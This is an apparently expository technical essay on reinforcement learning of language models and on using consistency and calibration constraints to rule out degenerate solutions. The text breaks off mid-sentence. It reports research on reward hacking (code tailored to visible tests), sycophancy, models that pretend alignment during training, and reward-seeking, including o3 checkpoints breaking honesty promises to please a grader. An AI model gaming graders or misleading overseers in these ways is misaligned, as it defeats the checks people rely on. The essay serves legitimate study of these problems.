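# Consistency and calibration constraints in the reinforcement learning of language models

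## Reinforcement learning of language models and the solutions it can settle on

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its outputs a numerical score and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers use it on language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after first training them on large amounts of text. Several quite different behaviours can earn the same score on the training problems, and some of them are useless or harmful on other problems. Consistency and calibration constraints are one proposed remedy. They add requirements on how a model's answers fit together and on how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, chosen so that only the intended behaviour meets them.

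### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a token and appending it to the text, so these probabilities also determine the probability of every possible answer. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. For the prompt "7 + 5", a policy might give "12" a probability of 0.9 and divide the remaining 0.1 among other replies. In the field's usual terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025, *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*).

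The trainer takes a prompt, samples several answers from the current model, gives each answer a reward, and adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its probabilities) to make answers with higher rewards more likely. It then repeats the process with new prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes one such run by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lasted 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 sampled answers per question. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the output followed a set format. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average accuracy for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

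The update needs some notion of a *good* answer, and a raw reward does not supply it: on an easy question every answer may earn the full mark. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, compares each answer with the others sampled for the same question. Its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. Say 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the former and lowers that of the latter, and a clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from a large shift. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 wrong, there is no difference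 to learn from. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains another network of comparable size to estimate the reward to expect; GRPO does without it, which saves a good deal of memory.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), an automatic check decides the reward, for example by comparing the reply with a known answer or running a test suite. A model asked for 18 − 12 earns the reward if and only if the last number in its reply is 6. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models. Their training gave 10 points for a verifiably correct reply and none otherwise.

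Checks of this sort are attractive partly because the alternative, a second model that predicts human preferences, is easy to exploit. Earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how it is computed is called *reward hacking*. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks for this reason, and used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of a later 1,700-step stage. Models can hack exact checks too. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) studies a typical programming hack, in which the model writes a function that simply returns the value the visible test expects and fails on tests the model has not seen.

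### One reward, three policies

As a simpler case, suppose a developer rewards correct answers to arithmetic problems, and the prompts come from students who include their own attempt: "What is 18 − 12? I think it is 6." The students are right 95% of the time. A policy can earn reward by calculating, by copying the student's number, or by producing a number that looks plausible for a familiar problem and presenting it as certain. The three strategies compare as follows, using invented but reasonable figures.

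| Policy | Correct on training prompts | Correct when the student is wrong | Correct on long, unfamiliar sums with no suggestion | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates | 95% | 95% | 80% | Lower on harder sums |
| Copies | 95% | 0% | Nothing to copy | Always high |
| Guesses | 95% | 95% | 15% | Always 100% |

The average reward is identical in all three rows. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) builds its test prompts around the same ambiguity. If the user claims that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model replies 6, the model could be either echoing the user or calculating the answer. If the user claims 5 instead, echoing gives 5 and calculating gives 6.

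Copying and confident guessing are *degenerate solutions*, meaning policies that score well on the training objective without doing the intended task. The term covers more than reward hacking. When the copying policy earns its reward, its number is correct, so the checker has made no mistake. The problem is that too few prompts distinguish copying from calculating. The difference shows mainly on *out-of-distribution* problems, which come from a different source or are of a different kind than the training data, such as a chemistry exam for a policy that has only seen students' sums. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point strongly, arguing that training leaves everything outside its distribution unconstrained and that even inside it, several patterns of action can yield similar rewards.

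Real models can learn to copy the user's answer. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct, a small open model, on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed the right answer. The target responses praised the user, confirmed the answer and then solved the problem step by step. After training, the model also confirmed wrong answers. This is *sycophancy*, agreeing with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct. In another of their experiments, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. The model came to rely on this pattern and lost accuracy when the researchers reversed it. Both experiments show that a model can learn the wrong rule from data in which every answer is right. However, they used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written responses, so they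 do not show that reinforcement learning would produce the same shortcuts.

The reward formula is enough to explain confident guessing. The simplest form of RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, while "I don't know" gets the same reward as an error. If a guess at a sum has a 10% chance of being correct, the expected reward is 0.1 for guessing and 0 for abstaining.

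### The KL penalty and its exact solution

Many training runs include a brake. A *KL penalty* is a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training from human preferences, describes it as the most popular form of regularisation in that field as of 2026. Some work on reasoning omits it, including that of Damani and colleagues. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, the trainer maximises

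$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference agree, and it grows quickly when the policy favours answers that are very unlikely under the reference. The number $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given divergence from the reference.

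This problem has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns maximising $J$ into minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

Let $Z(x)$ be the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all answers, so that dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the denominator a proper probability distribution. The expression then equals the KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

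$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The new probability is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/\beta)$. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. When $\beta$ is very large, the policy barely changes. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the answers with the highest reward, and at zero nothing in the objective preserves variety. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward.

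Suppose that, in the arithmetic example, the student is right and the reference model calculates with probability 10%, copies with probability 30% and otherwise answers wrongly. Calculating and copying both give the correct answer, which earns a reward of 1. At $\beta = 1$, the exact solution calculates 16% of the time, copies 48% and errs 36%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the figures are about 25%, 74% and 1%. Copying remains exactly three times as likely as calculating at every value of $\beta$, because answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. The penalty can therefore preserve the reference model's bad habits as well as its good ones, and it does not distinguish between them. It has also failed to prevent reward hacking in some experiments.

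Practical values of $\beta$ vary widely. *Tulu 3* tried values from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that lower ones let the model drift further, which typically reduced its average score across benchmarks even where the trained skill improved. DeepSeek used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. If a correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the exact solution with $\beta = 0.001$ multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer over a wrong one by $e^{1000}$. The penalty barely restrains the model at that optimum, but real runs stop long before they reach it.

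### What decides between equal solutions

The solution a training run reaches depends on more than the objective. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes training settle on one solution rather than another that fits the training signal equally well. For example, a model that already tends to agree with users may learn to copy a user's answer where another model would learn to calculate it. In reinforcement learning, much of this bias comes from the starting model, because the update can only strengthen answers that the policy samples.

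*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small open models, which earned reward only for producing one particular film quotation in full. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned it. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and never learned it. Models first trained to avoid the quotation also failed, while those that had practised it learned quickly. By the same mechanism, a model that copies often and calculates rarely will get most of its early reward for copying.

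Clay and colleagues also discuss the odder finding that purely random rewards on mathematics prompts can improve some models. Their explanation is that the answers a model already tends to give appear most often in the samples, and so receive the most reward by chance. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has a strong mathematical background, showed the effect, but OLMo 3 did not.

Researchers disagree about how far the starting model limits the outcome. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the internal features of several models through training and found small, gradual changes, mostly in features tied to formatting. Adjusting those features by hand recovered around 80% of the gain from reinforcement learning, which suggests that training mainly brought out what was already in the model. But Clay and colleagues report that partial credit for near misses can teach behaviour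 the starting model almost never shows. They attribute the limit to all-or-nothing rewards, which RLVR normally uses.

### Consistency and calibration as extra requirements

If the reward does not distinguish calculating from copying, a developer can add a requirement that does. DeepSeek did something similar on a small scale. Its first model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning because the reward covered only format and the final answer. The company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which improved readability but slightly lowered performance. A *constraint* in this sense is a requirement on the model's behaviour added to the main objective, either as a strict condition or as a penalty.

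Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a much broader use of the idea. They argue that standard training scores each answer on its own, while many faults are visible only when several answers are compared. A model is *consistent* if its outputs on related inputs, or in repeated samples, relate to each other as they should. For example, it should answer 6 to 18 − 12 whether a student suggests 6 or 5. Pres and colleagues express such a requirement as a function that scores a group of prompts and answers together, for instance 0 if the answers fit and −1 if they clash. It is often possible to check whether the answers fit without knowing the correct ones.

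A model is *calibrated* if the answers it gives with confidence $q$ are right a fraction $q$ of the time. For example, of 100 sums that it answers with 70% confidence, about 70 should be correct. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as another case of consistency, between a model's description of its own reliability and its actual record. Checking this kind of consistency requires an answer key to establish which answers were right.

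Each requirement exposes a different fault in the arithmetic example. Copying fails the consistency test when the developer changes the suggested number. Confident guessing may pass that test, since the guess need not depend on the student's suggestion, but it fails on calibration once the sums are hard enough for guesses to go wrong. A model that calculates the answer and reports its confidence honestly can meet both requirements and still earn the original reward.

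Constraints also have degenerate solutions. A policy that answers "7" to every sum is perfectly consistent, whatever answer is suggested to it. One that answers every sum wrongly and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples can collapse onto a single answer. Pres and colleagues warn that models may become so cautious that they never contradict themselves, and recommend keeping an ordinary objective alongside the constraint or limiting how far the model may drift.

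The choice of what to compare matters too, because a consistency check that looked only at the verdict would pass a model that told every student "you are right". In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven consistency methods on 108 *model organisms*, which are models trained to show a particular fault so that researchers can study it. One fault was sycophancy, produced by training on divisor problems in which the user is always right. The models were open, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the effects varied significantly. *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, accordingly lists as an open question whether consistency training can remove misalignment that is present from the start.

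## Why ruling out solutions can improve generalisation

The case for constraints is an argument by elimination. Training on a reward can end in several policies, and a requirement that removes more of the bad ones improves the chance of ending in a good one. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. The reward leaves many policies tied.
2. The learner's inductive bias breaks the tie.
3. The constraint excludes more bad policies than good ones.
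4. What the constraint enforces in training also holds on new inputs.

A constraint can help only if the reward does not single out the intended policy and training does not reliably find it anyway. The constraint must also rule out bad policies more than good ones, and it must hold beyond the training prompts.

### Many policies, one reward

Such ties are usually called *underspecification*, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues popularised in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different predictors that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution. In an epidemic, for example, infections initially grow at the transmission rate minus the recovery rate, so we can estimate only the difference between the two from early case counts. Transmission and recovery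 rates of 0.5 and 0.3 per day give the same early curve as 0.3 and 0.1. But in the standard model, infections peak at about 9% of the population with the first pair of rates and 30% with the second.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in working systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The classifiers' accuracy was almost identical on the standard test but varied much more on distorted pictures. Ordinary testing would have missed this difference because the test pictures resembled the training pictures.

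RLVR leaves even more solutions open, since it usually checks only the final answer and not the reasoning the model writes before it. Koller (2026) proved in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that this kind of training permits unlimited language drift, a slide into strange or apparently nonsensical wording. Supervised fine-tuning does not permit it. In Koller's experiments, drift appeared when the model had to learn reasoning that training could not simply draw out of the starting model.

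A model's motives are harder for a grader to inspect than its outputs. Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that reward also determines a model's motives even less than it determines its actions, because many motives can produce the same action. A model that is nice and one that is only pretending to be nice may behave identically throughout training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a forum essay, uses "motive" to mean a description of a system's inputs and outputs that helps to predict its decisions, which need not imply feelings or a long-term goal. The researchers also suggest that if several motives earn the same reward, a developer might be able to encourage a better one without giving up any performance. By the same reasoning, though, good behaviour in training would not show whether the attempt had worked.

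Small chance differences during training can lead to very different models. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model, 60 times from the same starting point and on the same prompts in the same order. The model graded its own answers from 0 to 9. Some runs ended with claims of human-like feelings, others with declarations of party loyalty or strings of hyphenated words. This was a toy project, and it is only weak evidence that different solutions can tie under a fixed reward, because the model's grading could change along with its answers.

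### How training breaks a tie

*The behavioral selection model* predicts the outcome of training from how far a pattern of thought leads to behaviour that training reinforces and how likely the pattern was to begin with. When two policies earn the same reward, their initial likelihoods determine which one prevails. The effect can be larger than the starting probabilities suggest, because training tends to enlarge an early lead. Geodesic, a research group, illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics with a toy model of reinforcement learning.

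The arithmetic example shows the mechanism. Take again the model that calculates 10% of the time, copies 30% and otherwise errs. In the simplest version of the policy update, each strategy $k$ has an adjustable score $\theta_k$, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\theta_k}$. One step changes the score by

$$\Delta\theta_k = \eta\,\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\pi_k$ the strategy's current probability, $r_k$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward, here 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the score for calculating rises by 0.06 and that for copying by 0.18. After this single step the model calculates 11% of the time and copies 38%, so copying is now about 3.4 times as likely instead of three times. The exact solution under a KL penalty would have kept the ratio at three. Real networks share their weights among strategies, which makes their dynamics messier.

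The inductive bias depends on which features of a task are easier to pick up, as well as on the starting probabilities. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022), an agent rewarded for reaching a coin learned to run to the right, where the coin had always been. Brown and Young (2026) studied the question more systematically in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using over 100 training sequences and over 250 environments outside the training distribution, and found that salient features drive how the agents generalise. A student's suggested answer in the prompt is plausibly a salient feature for a language model.

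The bias may not always favour the bad policy. Many models can already do simple subtraction, and for them calculating may be easier to reinforce than the shortcut. A constraint is most useful where the shortcut is easier and more common than the intended method.

### What exclusion is worth

If a constraint removes some policies without otherwise changing which ones training favours, its effect on the odds is simple:

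$$\text{odds of a good policy after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of good policies kept}}{\text{share of bad policies kept}}.$$

The shares are weighted by how likely training is to reach each policy. Suppose training produces a copying policy three times as often as a calculating one, and a test with altered suggestions rejects 95% of copying policies and mistakenly rejects 5% of calculating ones. The odds of calculating rise from 1:3 to 19:3, and its probability from 25% to 86%. A test that rejected half of each kind would leave the odds at 1:3.

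Learning theory offers another measure, the number of examples needed. Take a finite set $H$ of candidate rules, one of which is always right. A learner sees $m$ independent examples with their correct answers and picks any rule that fits them all. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen rule will be wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases, provided that

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

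The proof is short. A rule with an error rate above $\varepsilon$ fits any one random example with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it fits all $m$ examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all $m$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Requiring this to be at most $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the bound.

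For $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$ and $2^{20}$ candidate rules, about a million, the learner needs 338 examples. If a constraint cuts the candidates to $2^{10}$, it needs 199. Removing 99.9% of the candidates therefore saves about 41% of the examples. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of $|H|$, each halving of the set saves only about 14 examples here, so a constraint must rule out nearly all the candidates to make much difference. The guarantee also applies only if the correct rule remains in the set.

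### Excluding rules without an answer key

The saving in labelled examples matters most when solutions can be ruled out without labels. Blum and Mitchell showed how this could work in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). Their task was to recognise university course home pages among 1,051 web pages from computer science departments. Each page had two descriptions, the words on the page and the words in links to it. Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on each description, starting with just 12 labelled pages. Each classifier then labelled the unlabelled pages it was most confident about. These machine-made labels are usually called *pseudo-labels*. Both classifiers learned from the enlarged set, and the process was repeated. The combined classifier ended with an error rate of 5.0%, compared with 11.1% for one trained on the 12 labelled pages alone.

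The idea works because a correct pair of classifiers must agree about every page, while many incorrect pairs disagree on some pages, and this disagreement can be detected without labels. Blum and Mitchell's theoretical analysis assumes that either description, the page's text or the links, is enough to classify the page, and that the two are statistically independent once the page's true class is known. If the links only repeated the page's text, both classifiers could make the same mistakes, and comparing them would not reveal those mistakes.

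Balcan and Blum turned this into a general theory in *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2010). They define a *compatibility* score $\chi(h,x)$ between 0 and 1 that measures how well a rule $h$ meets a prior expectation on an input $x$. In co-training, the score is 1 if the two classifiers agree on a page and 0 otherwise. For a sycophancy test, it could be 1 if the answer stays the same when the user's suggestion changes. The rule's *unlabelled error rate* is one minus its average score over the input distribution, which the learner can estimate without any correct answers.

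If the correct rule is fully compatible, Balcan and Blum show that the following numbers of unlabelled and labelled examples are enough:

$$m_u = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right), \qquad m_l = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H_\varepsilon| + \ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right).$$

$H_\varepsilon$ is the set of rules whose unlabelled error rate is at most $\varepsilon$. If it contains $2^{10}$ of the original $2^{20}$ rules, the learner needs 352 unlabelled examples and 213 labelled ones, compared with 338 labelled ones if the learner ignores compatibility. The labelled figure is slightly above 199 because the theory now divides the permitted risk of failure between two steps. Using unlabelled examples to reduce the number of labelled ones is attractive when questions are much easier to obtain than reliable answers, as is often the case for language models.

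Labels are still necessary because two classifiers can agree on every page but be wrong. Both might call every page a course page, much like the policy that answers "7" to every sum, or both might get every page wrong in the same way. A few labelled examples rule out both solutions.

### From the training distribution to new situations

These bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution and that the learner later faces the same distribution. Constraints on language models are meant to help in new situations, where the distribution differs. Reinforcement learning also breaks the independence assumption, because the answers the model learns from depend on what it has learned so far. The theory therefore explains why ruling out solutions could help, but it cannot guarantee that a policy that ignores suggestions about subtraction will also ignore them about chemistry.

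There is still some reason to hope for transfer, because the requirement that 18 − 12 should equal 6 whoever is asking applies to every prompt, while copying the students' answers is rewarded only in the one set of prompts where the students are usually right. Pres and colleagues suggest that training on a range of such requirements may teach models to respect consistency more broadly, much as training on instructions in a few formats teaches them to follow instructions in others. This is a conjecture by analogy. A model could equally learn a separate habit for each type of question, and only experiments on unfamiliar types can show which it learns.

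A developer can also reduce how far a constraint has to generalise. During training, they can check whether the model's answers to chemistry prompts agree, even if nobody has verified those answers, so chemistry is no longer entirely new to the model. They can't do the same for calibration, which requires an answer key.

### Preferences in place of prohibitions

The bound that counts rules is weak for language models because their weights can represent so many policies that $\ln|H|$ is enormous. Yet large networks often generalise well. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that a learner can keep a very large set of possible solutions as long as it has a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some of them over others that fit the data equally well. One of Wilson's examples is fitting a curve with a high-order polynomial while penalising the coefficients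 of higher powers more heavily. The fit stays simple when the data are simple but can become complicated if the data require it.

The mathematics needs only a small change. Before seeing the data, assign each rule a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to 1. In the simple setting above, the number of examples needed to trust a rule that fits them all becomes

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

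If all the rules have equal weight, the bound is the same as before. Suppose instead that the 1,024 rules that meet a constraint share 90% of the weight and the other million or so share 10%. If the correct rule meets the constraint, the learner needs 201 examples, only two more than if the other rules were banned. If the correct rule violates the constraint, the learner needs 384 examples, which is more than the original 338, but under a strict ban it would never find the rule, however much data it had.

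This is a good argument for using a penalty rather than a strict condition when a developer is unsure whether a constraint is right. But the penalty must be mild enough for evidence to outweigh it. Wilson's argument also depends on training settling on rules with high weight. Writing a preference into the objective does not ensure this, because the optimiser and the starting model have their own biases.

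### Constraints that exclude nothing or exclude the wrong policy

Some constraints do not distinguish between the candidates. Suppose the copying policy from the arithmetic example always reports 95% confidence. Because the students are right 95% of the time, the policy is perfectly calibrated on the training prompts. A calculating policy with the same confidence and accuracy is also perfectly calibrated, so a calibration penalty would not distinguish between them unless the prompts included groups of students who were right at different rates, or sums of varying difficulty.

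A constraint does harm if the intended policy violates it. A model should give the same answer to a subtraction problem whatever the user believes, but requiring it to give the same advice about a medicine whether or not the user mentions an allergy would penalise the right behaviour. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency training may hurt performance on tasks that require flexibility or attention to context, and they consider it an open question when the training makes models robust and when it makes them harmfully rigid. They argue that in high-stakes uses, some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting for a model that can consistently explain its own behaviour.

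Even a sensible constraint may reduce reward. Koller proves that any limit on language drift also limits expected reward, and concludes that readable reasoning may reduce performance at the frontier. The loss need not be large, though. DeepSeek's reward for sticking to one language lowered performance only slightly.

Constraints may also just move the difficulty, since someone still has to decide which answers should fit together and how. Pres and colleagues argue that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than writing the ideal response, and that language models can do much of the judging. This is convincing for arithmetic and plain factual contradictions, but less so for the allergy case, where the hard part is deciding which differences between prompts should matter.

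The objection from scale is based on the history of AI. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) describes how, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, methods that relied on human knowledge of the problem eventually lost to general methods that made better use of growing computing power. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that structure built into a network's design has often brought limited gains compared with scale, and that more general designs have often made it obsolete.

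Pres and colleagues answer that a consistency constraint scores only a model's outputs and leaves its architecture alone, so developers can keep using general-purpose networks and large-scale training. An *equivariant* network, by contrast, has an architecture that forces its output to change in a prescribed way when its input does, such as rotating along with a rotated image. They also doubt that scale will be enough. They say ordinary training can produce consistent behaviour if the data cover enough cases, but easily available data are close to running out and sycophancy persists.

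The reply deals with the engineering half of the objection, but broader data, synthetic examples or better reward checks may still achieve the same result with less human guesswork. The evidence from architectures is also less one-sided than the historical lesson suggests. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer et al., 2024) compared equivariant and ordinary networks on a task about colliding rigid bodies. The equivariant networks made better use of limited data, though ordinary networks could close that gap with extra transformed examples and enough passes through them. The equivariant networks still did better at every computing budget tested. However, they relied on an exact symmetry of physical space, and few rules about conversation are exact.

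### More varied training and reward-seeking

Developers can also break ties by adding more varied problems. If some students in the training data are wrong, copying earns less reward than calculating, so developers don't need a separate constraint. But the added variety also changes which kinds of strategy training favours.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. For example, if 1,000 updates are split evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can benefit from about 100 updates. With 100 environments, that falls to about 10. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all 1,000 in both cases.

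Careful calculation is a strategy of this sort, but *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly, may be another. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches a similar conclusion with a separate toy model, in which enough diversity in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very unlikely. Plotting the diversity required against the initial probability of reward-seeking on logarithmic scales gives a roughly straight line, which indicates an approximate power law.

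Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, since a model can seek reward without hacking anything. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that notices it could write code tailored to the visible tests, reasons that a grader would probably catch this, and solves the task properly. On that task, its output may be identical to that of a model that never thought about the grader.

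Since the two can behave identically, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, altered what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned, for instance, that the grader rewards double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

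$$R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double}),$$

where $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. Including the users matters, because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing. As a check, the researchers applied the method to model organisms that they had trained to please either the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks it picked out the right one each time.

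They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Comparisons without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed relatively little, which suggests training had increased sensitivity to the grader in particular.

In a more worrying test, the model could either keep a promise of honesty or break it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. In a separate experiment on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, training to reward-hack increased the average shift towards the grader's side from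 33 to 86 percentage points.

Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, mainly coding. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the pattern during a training course, using published versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and found no such effect. RLVR therefore does not always produce measurable reward-seeking, and it is not yet clear which features of the o3 run were responsible.

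Reward-seeking is especially hard to rule out with constraints. Rewarding consistency gives a reward-seeking model an incentive to be consistent wherever it expects a grader to check, so the constraint may fail to separate it from the intended policy. Højmark and colleagues point out that widening the training distribution can fail in the same way, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader also earns high reward on the new prompts. A constraint could still expose a model that misjudges what the grader checks, or one that cannot meet the requirement without doing the task properly.

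## How a constraint enters training, and how it relates to regularisation

Before a requirement such as "give the same answer whatever the student suggests" can affect training, someone has to turn it into a number. Pres and colleagues do this with their group score, the *consistency function* $\phi$. Training should raise its average when the model answers each prompt separately:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_i\sim\pi(\cdot|x_i)}\left[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\right].$$

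In most of their examples the function has the form

$$\phi = \mathbf{1}\left[R(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow S(y_1,\dots,y_n)\right]-1,$$

where $R$ is a relation between the prompts and $S$ is the relation that should then hold between the answers. A group that fits scores 0 and a clash scores −1. Unrelated prompts score 0 whatever the answers are.

Suppose two prompts ask for 18 − 12, one from a student who suggests 6 and one from a student who suggests 5. The model answers 6 to the first prompt 90% of the time and to the second 40% of the time, and otherwise answers 5. The two answers agree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the average score is −0.58.

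This score also penalises randomness. A policy that replies 6 with probability 0.9 to both students ignores their suggestions completely, but two of its answers agree only 82% of the time. The penalty does little harm in subtraction, where there is one right answer. For a request with many good answers, $S$ should test whether the answers are compatible rather than identical.

### What the function can compare

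The requirement about the two students is an *invariance*, meaning that a particular change to the prompt should not affect the answer. If $f$ is the model, $g$ the change and $x$ the prompt, the requirement is $f(g(x)) = f(x)$. The change could also be a paraphrase, or a hint about the user's background that is irrelevant to the question.

Under an *equivariance*, applying a change $g$ to the input should produce a matching change $g'$ in the answer, so that $f(g(x)) = g'(f(x))$. If $g$ swaps the two numbers in a subtraction, $g'$ flips the sign of the result. Pres and colleagues extend the idea to facts, so a model that comes to accept a statement should reject whatever contradicts it.

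They also describe requirements that answers be alike within a class of prompts and different between classes. Their example is groups of users with different values. The same form would suit advice about a medicine, which should be the same for everyone with a given allergy and different for people without it. This partly addresses the worry about rigidity, although someone still has to define the classes.

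The function can also compare a model's behaviour with its own description of that behaviour. If a model's written reasoning says that a hint decided its answer, removing the hint should change the answer. Calibration fits here too. The description is the probability $q$ that the model gives for answering a question correctly, and the behaviour is a set of $N$ sampled answers, with $a_i = 1$ for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The function is

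$$\phi_{\text{cal}} = s\!\left(q,\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\right),$$

where $s$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the model states the true probability. One choice is minus the squared difference. A model that claims 70% and gets 8 of 16 answers right then scores −0.04, and it would have scored 0 by claiming 50%.

When a model's description of itself doesn't match its behaviour, training can change either one. A model that claims never to flatter users, but does, could start admitting it or stop flattering. Calibration training is meant to change the description, while training a model on its own critiques is meant to change the behaviour.

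Pres and colleagues raise a safety objection to their own proposal. Strong pressure for consistency across many situations might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when someone is testing it. They reply that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report a deceptive intention. This reply assumes that the training also works when a model is deceptive, which is the hardest case to check.

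Pres and colleagues acknowledge that the score $\phi$, if learned from human feedback, can be hacked like any other learned reward.

### Strict conditions, penalties and filtered data

Write $L(\pi)$ for the ordinary objective, such as expected reward. The strict version of the constraint is

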